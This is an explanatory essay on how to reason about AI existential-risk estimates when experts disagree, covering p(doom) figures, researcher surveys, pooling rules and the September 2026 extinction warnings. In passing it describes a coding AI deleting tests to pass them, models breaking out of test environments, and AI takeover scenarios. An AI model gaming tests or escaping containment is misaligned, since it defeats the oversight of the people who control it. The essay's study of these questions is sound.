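# Forming a working model of AI existential risk when leading experts disagree

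## What the experts disagree about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Researchers have debated it for decades, and politicians and newspapers joined in after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023. Some of the people who know these systems best think the risk is too small to worry about, while others expect catastrophe if companies carry on as they are.

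A newcomer can't judge these experts by their track records, as one could with two weather forecasters, because an AI existential catastrophe has never happened. If one did happen, people might not survive to compare the forecasts. Waiting for the experts to agree doesn't avoid the problem, because governments, companies and students choosing a career all act on some view of the risk, even if they have never put a figure on it.

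### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors rebuilt. *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

*Timelines* are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability, for example "an even chance, by 2032, of AI that can do any job a person can do from a laptop". The stated level matters as much as the date, since two people can both say "human-level AI" and mean systems that would arrive ten years apart. *Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A ten-year takeoff could give a parliament time to pass a law, find that it didn't work and replace it, while a six-month takeoff might be over before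 the parliament had finished debating the first law. *Superintelligence*, the far end of a takeoff, is AI much better than the best humans at almost everything.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A coding system asked to get a program through its tests is misaligned if it deletes the tests instead of repairing the program. The *tractability* of alignment is how likely researchers are to achieve it with the time and effort available. Someone who expects ordinary debugging to be enough would rate tractability high. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, rates it fairly low. Patel (2026) interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* and reported that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence.

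### How timelines, takeoff and alignment fit together

Timelines determine how long people have to prepare. Once AI is doing serious research, takeoff speed determines how many chances they get to notice a fault and correct it while they still can. Tractability determines how much preparation is needed.

A crude model shows the connection. Let T be the years until AI matches human researchers, S the years the takeoff then lasts, and N the years of work alignment still needs. Humanity survives if N is no larger than T + S.

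Ruth and Omar, an invented pair, agree on timelines, since both expect human-level research AI in five years. Ruth thinks alignment needs about four more years of engineering and that the takeoff will last another five years. That gives her ten years to do four years of work, so she puts her p(doom) at 1%. Omar thinks alignment needs fifteen years and that the takeoff will last six months. That leaves only five and a half years for the work, so he puts his p(doom) at 70%.

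News about timelines wouldn't do much to bring them together either. If Ruth learned that human-level AI was two years away rather than five, she would still think there were seven years to do four years' work. Omar could relax only if the date moved back by nearly a decade. Each of the three quantities affects a person's conclusion only when their views on the other two leave the outcome in doubt.

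The sum leaves out a lot. If AI systems do the research, a year of alignment research in the middle of a takeoff might be worth far more than a year now, and the plan Christiano discussed with Patel relies on this hope. It might instead be worth less, because nobody could check the work. The three quantities also affect one another, which is clearest in Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

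He begins with timelines, writing that full automation of AI research could take "anywhere from several months to several years". Automated researchers would then improve their successors, and this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, he writes, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Such runaway progress, known as an *intelligence explosion*, would make alignment technically harder and failure more harmful. So in his picture N grows as S shrinks, and anyone who estimates the two separately and combines them as if they were unrelated will get the wrong answer.

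### The stated probabilities, and what they are probabilities of

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for helping to found modern AI and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, a remark that prompted the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. A table in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at above 95%. The median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers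 was 5%.

These estimates don't all cover the same event or period, so they can't be directly ranked by how worried each expert is. Hubinger gives at least a 10% chance that everybody dies by 2036. Christiano gives a 15% chance that humans permanently lose control by 2029, which might or might not kill most of them. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and 15% over three years is about 5% a year. The annual rates therefore differ about fivefold, even though the totals look close. This comparison is rough because Christiano's estimate covers a broader event and Hubinger's is only a lower limit.

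The date alone can create a disagreement. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, sees "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030", in the words quoted by an opinion column in the Financial Express. That claim and Hubinger's could both be true, if all the danger falls after 2030. (Huang also called the predictions "complete nonsense", so the two men do disagree. Those two sentences just don't establish it.)

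Estimates also depend on which event they describe. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader who saw the two figures in different newspapers might think he had changed his mind.

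Forecasts also depend on what the forecaster assumes people will do. In lectures in November 2026, Christiano called an AI takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but hoped the figure would be much lower with realistic policy (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Yudkowsky and Soares dislike single p(doom) figures because a high one could mean either that a person thinks the world can't prevent the catastrophe or that they think it can but won't, and only the first is a reason to give up.

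If two people estimate the risk of the same event by the same date, under the same assumption about policy, any remaining gap between their estimates is a factual disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and how hard it will be to make safe. Sometimes no gap remains, but more often a large one does, as it surely would between LeCun and Yudkowsky.

Differences in values can also cause disagreement. Two people can agree on a 10% risk, and on how many diseases advanced AI might cure, and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking because one of them gives more weight to generations not yet born. They can also disagree about what counts as a loss. If AI systems ended up in charge and nobody died, Christiano would regard that as "the end of human sovereignty" and work hard to avoid it, while someone else might be content to live comfortably under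 AI rule.

Disagreements that look like clashes of values sometimes turn out to be about facts. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10–25% and continues to build AI. The same article lists fear that a rival will ship first among the reasons AI companies keep going. Amodei may therefore differ from Yudkowsky and Soares on the factual question of whether one company's restraint would slow the others, rather than care less about the outcome.

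### Where such a number can come from

Shendruk thinks estimating p(doom) is worthless. Rain forecasts rest on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a hundred years of flights. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no base rate and nothing to put into a formula. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims need to be open to disproof.

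Several of the forecasters themselves agree with much of this. The International Business Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize, has described such estimates as wild guesses. Christiano said in his lectures that there is no quantitative model or reference class to rely on, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. He gives numbers anyway, to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

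Shendruk is right about where the numbers come from, but that doesn't make every hunch equally good. A hunch can contradict the same person's other beliefs, or depend on claims that anyone can check long before a catastrophe, such as whether AI takes over most AI research by a certain year. Someone who rejects all the numbers still has to act, and usually acts like someone who thinks the risk is small.

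It helps to ask whether a figure comes from an *inside view*, a judgement based on one's own understanding of how something works, or an *outside view*, a judgement based on base rates, track records or other people's opinions. A couple who plan a new kitchen step by step and conclude that it will take six weeks are using an inside view. If they then ask their neighbours, whose kitchens all took twelve, they have added an outside view. It is hard to take an outside view of AI because it is unclear what to compare it with. No earlier invention has wiped out humanity, which is reassuring if AI belongs with the steam engine and the telephone. It is much less reassuring if the right comparison is with what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared.

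*Deference* means adopting a belief because someone else holds it. Newcomers can hardly avoid it, and experts do it too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Hinton's 2024 remark that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. After allowing for the opinions of others, he put it at 10 to 20%. Averaging that lower figure with his colleagues' estimates therefore counts some of their opinions twice.

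A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. The amount of work that alignment needs is a crux for Omar, because most of his worry would go away if he were convinced that it would take three years. Moving the arrival date a few years either way would not change his mind.

A newcomer who collects the cruxes and gives each a provisional probability has started a *working model*, an explicit, revisable set of linked probabilities and reasons that is good enough to act on. One sheet of paper might hold the chance of human-level research AI by 2031, the chance of a fast takeoff if that happens, and the chances that alignment fails given a fast takeoff and given a slow one. Each number would have next to it the reason for it and the news that would change it.

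### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a piece of news move the numbers on that sheet? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, which is a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, this is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), where H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given".

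Suppose you put the odds that your neighbours are on holiday at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Then you notice that their lights are off all evening. The chance of that is 90% if they are away and 30% if they aren't, since they might be out for dinner. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to 43%.

Then you see that the car has gone too. Say the chance of that is 80% if the neighbours are on holiday and 20% on an ordinary evening. A dinner out would explain both the dark windows and the missing car, so the 20% is too low once you know the lights are off. On evenings when the neighbours are in town but the lights are off, the car may be gone half the time. The proper ratio is therefore 80/50 = 1.6, which raises the probability to only 55%. Using 80/20, another factor of 4, would have taken the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Each new piece of evidence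 counts for what it adds to the evidence before it, and the same is true of the opinions of experts who have been reading one another.

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the conclusion. For example, one person might put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. Both then learn of an incident that they consider three times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. The first person moves to about 3% and the second to 75%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to about 72.

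The rule also explains why just waiting settles so little. Suppose one hypothesis puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it close to zero. Survival to 2036 has a 90% chance on the first and nearly 100% on the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Someone who gave the two hypotheses equal odds at the start would, after ten uneventful years, still give the first a 47% chance. Evidence that could separate them has to concern something they make very different predictions about, and it is more useful the sooner it appears.

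## Surveys of AI researchers and how to combine their numbers

Decisive evidence may be years away, so one substitute is to ask many AI researchers what they expect. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept the questions almost identical so that it could track changes in opinion.

### What researchers said about extinction

The survey median of 5% mentioned earlier comes from the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Grace and her colleagues wrote to some 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

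The survey randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The 1,321 people asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 655 people whose version added a limit of 100 years gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The 661 people whose version specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

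The median for extinction through loss of control was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general. It can't be more probable, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. A terrorist could also use AI to design a virus, for instance. Nobody contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions, but naming a mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to picture.

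Nearly all respondents also had to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of only 9%. They had to assume that such AI will exist, which should have raised the figure if anything. Having to leave room for the good outcomes probably lowered it.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question rose to 10%, and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, which puts the upper quartile at about 25%.

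The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose by only about two points. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until just over half of them answer 10% or more, and then jump. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents already answered 10% or more, depending on the question.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 survey also asked when machines would outperform people, again in two ways. One group estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could perform every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

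The researchers put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks, though the two should be about the same. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do all tasks better than people, they can do the surgeon's job better too. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years, with dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have included the time employers take to adopt a machine, although the question told them not to. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

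Smaller changes to a question also affect the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI fell nearly a millionfold when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. The effect might be much smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but these medians are not reliable to the second digit.

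The changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because a misleading question biases the answers in roughly the same way each time it is asked. The date for tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 and then 2042, while the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116 and then 2098. In the latest round, researchers' answers to the two questions still differed by about half a century, but both dates had moved earlier in every round.

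### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 didn't reply, and about 90% didn't in 2024. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, the medians are too high. Arithmetic alone can't rule this out, because if everyone who didn't reply in 2023 put the risk at zero, the true median would be zero.

The reply therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives at length. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, which suggests that few people quit when they saw the word "extinction". Professional safety researchers probably did reply more often, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which roughly limits how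 many could have been safety researchers. Respondents who had thought about the subject only a little, or hardly at all, also gave a median of 5%.

This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners filled in the survey, but a weaker one to the opposite possibility, that some people ignored the invitation because they find the subject silly. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of those who didn't reply, or 8 or 9 of every 100 people invited. If they would all have answered zero, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which in 2023 was still 5%. The survey would be badly wrong only if the majority who didn't reply differed a lot from those who did, for reasons unrelated to how much they had thought about AI risk.

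The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that most groups of researchers responded to the survey at similar rates. But women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher extinction figures, so their lower response rate pulled the overall result down.

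Another complaint is that the respondents aren't experts on the question. In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter doubted that so broad a group could all have relevant expertise, and another answered that the survey was aimed at machine-learning researchers, not risk specialists. Both are right. Publishing a paper on image recognition shows that someone understands the technology, but it is little evidence that they can forecast what governments and companies will do with it. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew on.

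### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its respondents instead. Every month, it surveys AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts the same questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this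 happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The assumption is easy to drop when repeating the date. An 80% chance that AGI comes this century, times an even chance that it comes by 2050 if so, is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts' date for a 75% chance, under the same assumption, was 2065. Drawing a straight line between the two puts an unconditional even chance in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since medians from separate questions needn't multiply neatly.)

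AGI as LEAP defines it looks easier to build than the machines AI Impacts asks about, which must do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. Yet LEAP's forecast date is eight years later. One reason may be that the LEAP question requires a product to be on sale and half the panel to agree that it qualifies.

The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, so the middle half of their forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. That range describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with one another. Suppose half the members of one panel are certain of 2030 and half are certain of 2060, while every member of a second panel thinks the two dates equally likely. Averaging the members' forecasts, as AI Impacts does, gives the same result for both panels. Yet somebody on the first panel already has the right answer, so it would be worth finding out what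 each half thinks the other has missed. The second panel's members already agree, so they need new evidence.

Reports of a survey can misstate what a figure measures, as happened with one LEAP question. The panel had to predict what share of its own members would judge, in 2030, that AI had followed a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected, according to an update under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress a probability of zero.

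One of the panel's short-range forecasts already looks too slow. METR, a research organization, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take humans. When the April wave opened, the best system could finish tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This is only one forecast on one benchmark, but it gives some reason to suspect that the panel's longer timelines are also too slow.

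### Four figures of 10%

Survey figures need the same three checks as individual experts' estimates (which event, by when, and conditional on what), plus a check on who was surveyed.

Several studies published in 2026 arrived at roughly 10%. These include the AI Impacts median and an estimate from LEAP's ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative reached a similar figure when it questioned 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kauk (2026) did too when he asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

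| Figure | Event | By when | Conditional on | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Nothing | Authors at six AI venues |
| 10%, LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Chosen experts |
| Over 10% for each of 18 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Business as usual | Chosen experts |
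| 10% (Kauk) | Same as AI Impacts | No limit | Nothing | Language models |

The MIT event is the furthest from an existential catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the world could absorb a loss of $100 billion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presented the MIT figure as less alarming than Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everybody. The event is certainly less alarming, but its probability is no lower than Hinton's. The experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 separate risks, over only five years, and NDTV reported this as a single 10% chance.

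The median expert's 10% in the LEAP survey assumes rapid AI progress, and it falls to 2% if progress is slow. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance should put the risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The panel's own 23% can't be used as the chance of rapid progress, because it is not a probability.

Who answers a survey can affect the result more than the other factors do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organizers of an event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had used. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but people who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are also a very unusual sample. Kauk's language models probably repeat what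 they learned from the same published material, including earlier surveys, so 241 answers from them may amount to only a handful of independent opinions.

### Three ways to average five experts

Suppose the four questions raise no difficulty, and five experts estimate the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. An *opinion pooling* rule combines these estimates into one figure.

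The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by five, which gives 23.2%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The geometric mean of odds takes longer. Turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. Multiply the five together and take the fifth root:

pooled odds = (0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.065

Odds of 0.065 to 1 are a probability of 6.1%. So the same five people can support 5%, 6.1% or 23.2%.

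The expert at 90% contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points, and without that expert the mean would be 6.5%. Letting one expert affect the mean this much is reasonable if each of the five has a one-in-five chance of being the one who understands the situation, because a 20% chance that the true risk is 90% is serious whatever the other four believe.

If the least worried expert says 0.0001% rather than 0.1%, the mean barely moves, from 23.22% to 23.20%, and the median doesn't change, but the geometric pool falls by almost three-quarters, to 1.6%. Yet hardly anyone can judge the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in a million. If instead the most worried expert says 99.9999% rather than 90%, the geometric pool jumps to 40%. An answer of exactly 0% makes the pool zero regardless of the other answers, so whoever does the pooling must first decide how to handle zeros.

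But the geometric rule has the advantage of giving the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose all five experts learn of an incident with a likelihood ratio of 3. The geometric rule gives 16.4% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 31% if they update first and 48% if their estimates are pooled first.

The arithmetic mean works better when an event has parts, because the averaged parts still add up to the averaged total. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction, while another gives 9% and 1%. Both put the total at 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5% for each part, which also totals 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.1% for each part, which totals only 6.1%.

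Combining forecasts of dates requires even more choices. AI Impacts asks each person for three points, such as the years by which machines have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task. It then fits a smooth curve through each person's points and takes the arithmetic mean of the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. A headline date such as 2047 therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices as well as on the researchers' answers.

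### Extremizing, and why tournaments may mislead

All three averages can be too close to 50%. Suppose two detectives begin with even odds that the butler did it. Each then finds a separate clue with a likelihood ratio of 3, so each says 75%. Averaging their answers gives 75%, but anyone who saw both clues would have odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. *Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the pooled figure further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Here the right power is 2, since 3² = 9.

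The best evidence for extremizing the geometric mean of odds comes from a forecasting tournament on world affairs that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave more weight to forecasters with good records and extremized the combined forecast, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Its statisticians found that an extremized average of log odds, which is equivalent to an extremized geometric mean of odds, forecast better than a plain mean or median.

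Those questions had answers within months, and there were hundreds of them, so the team could see which power worked. If one pooling rule gave 6.1% to each of a hundred comparable events and another gave 1.6%, we would expect about six of the events to happen under the first rule and about two under the second, so we could begin to tell which was more accurate. We can't test the rules this way on AI catastrophe, because it is a single event that hasn't happened yet.

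The direction of the adjustment also depends on the probability the experts started from. The detectives started at 50%, so it made sense to push their answer away from 50%. Squaring the five experts' pooled odds in the same way cuts their 6.1% to 0.4%. But suppose they would all have put the risk at 1% before looking at any evidence about AI. Then the evidence, on balance, has raised their estimate, and someone who had all of it should go higher still. The same method, measured from 1%, gives about 30%, and there is no base rate for choosing the starting point.

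Extremizing also assumes that each expert has information the others lack. AI researchers read the same papers and one another's forecasts, so the correction for them should be smaller, perhaps zero. Until someone has worked out how much new information each expert adds, it is safer to record the five estimates separately on the sheet, next to whichever average one prefers.

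## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and whom to trust

A plain average gives every expert the same weight, though some surely know more than others. In September 2026, millions of people had to decide which experts knew more. Researchers at leading AI companies publicly warned that AI might kill everyone within ten years, while the head of Nvidia said there was no chance of the world ending by 2030.

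### Who said what

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

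Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct, and gave his figure of more than 10% in the same reply. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure, and he called it "not unreasonable", according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The International Business Times reports that Hinton also said on the programme that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

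Huang's "complete nonsense" remark was not a reply to Coxon. He made it to Axios in July, two months before the resignation, according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*. He responded to Coxon at a Goldman Sachs conference two days after Coxon's posts. An investor who was there said Huang called Coxon's comments "deeply untrue" (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’*).

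The BBC also found people from the AI companies who didn't share the alarm. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale*, an Albanian retelling of the BBC's report, describes interviews with people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Some responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated, because the warnings lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and then founded an AI safety research company, said people joked partly because the industry had been discussing the idea for years.

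Coxon had claimed both that AI developers believe they might kill everyone and that they might be right. The laughter is evidence only about what developers believe, and it refutes Coxon only if he meant all of them. Fraser's remark is about whether they are right, but Hubinger could agree with it, because someone who puts the risk a little above 10% can't also think that AI will inevitably kill everyone.

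### A novice and two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice lacks the expertise to settle the matter by checking their reasoning, but Goldman thought the novice could still look at five things: the arguments the experts give, including their replies to each other; how many other experts agree with each of them; what qualified judges think of them, as shown for instance by degrees and prizes; their interests and biases; and their track records.

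Goldman divides the statements in experts' arguments into *esoteric* ones, which only experts can assess, and *exoteric* ones, which anyone can. A claim that some training method would keep a superintelligence obedient is esoteric. Readers can much more easily judge whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning one, because Hubinger, who leads the team that would write the plan, says there isn't one.

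In one of his two arguments, Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the 10% was "not grounded on science", in an interview covered in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). Hinton more or less agrees, and has called such figures wild guesses. But a guess can be too low as easily as too high, so this objection doesn't support a figure of zero.

He made a better argument when he compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. But engineers made cars safer by studying crashes, each of which killed only a few people. The comparison holds if AI fails in small ways first and people learn from the failures in time. Both sides can cite the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments. Nvidia has since released a system for isolating and monitoring AI agents, which it says could have stopped the attack on the software platform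 Hugging Face. Coxon called such events "warning shots". IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also told CNN that today's models pose no extinction risk. He is worried about much more capable models, so a tool that contains today's agents doesn't address his concern.

Coxon's own argument was thin. A column in Fortune (2026) criticized him for giving no proof and no specific examples for regulators to act on. He partly conceded this, writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. People who share his view often answer that an amateur boxer can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which punch will land. That's true, but the analogy assumes that AI will become far more capable than humans and will act against them, and it gives a novice who doubts either assumption no reason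 to accept it.

Goldman warns that quicker, smoother answers may also sway a novice. This could favor Huang, who has had decades of practice on stage, over Coxon, who had become famous about a day earlier.

### Why ten experts who agree may count as two

Many people agreed with Coxon. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. The same article reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and well-known critic of the industry, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans.

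Counting these names tells a novice little about how common their view is, because Zeteo picked its nine for sounding the alarm and their employers have thousands of other staff. Surveys are a better guide to what researchers as a whole think, if the questions are well chosen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a person might favour that because of cyberattacks or lost jobs rather than extinction.

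Even a fair count would overstate the evidence if the experts got their opinions from one another. Suppose each expert's estimate misses the truth by a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With independent experts it would be σ²/n. So the number of independent experts who would be worth as much as the n correlated ones is:

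effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. A hundred of them count as 1.98, and no number of them will count as more than 2. Three experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as 2.5. A novice would therefore do better to ask three people from very different backgrounds than everyone at one company.

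Here ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors. Agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. If ten doctors look at an X-ray and agree that a leg is broken, they probably agree because it is broken. Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers' views on extinction, so the formula shows only how much shared mistakes could matter.

Goldman describes the extreme case, a follower who believes whatever his guru believes. Once the novice knows the guru's opinion, the follower's agreement is equally probable whether that opinion is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even a thousand such followers give the novice no further evidence.

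In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked readers of two forums where people discuss AI risk whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the 91 responses. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a long forecast of AI timelines in 2020. Both answers were at least twice as common as any other. Christiano and Yudkowsky were in the next group.

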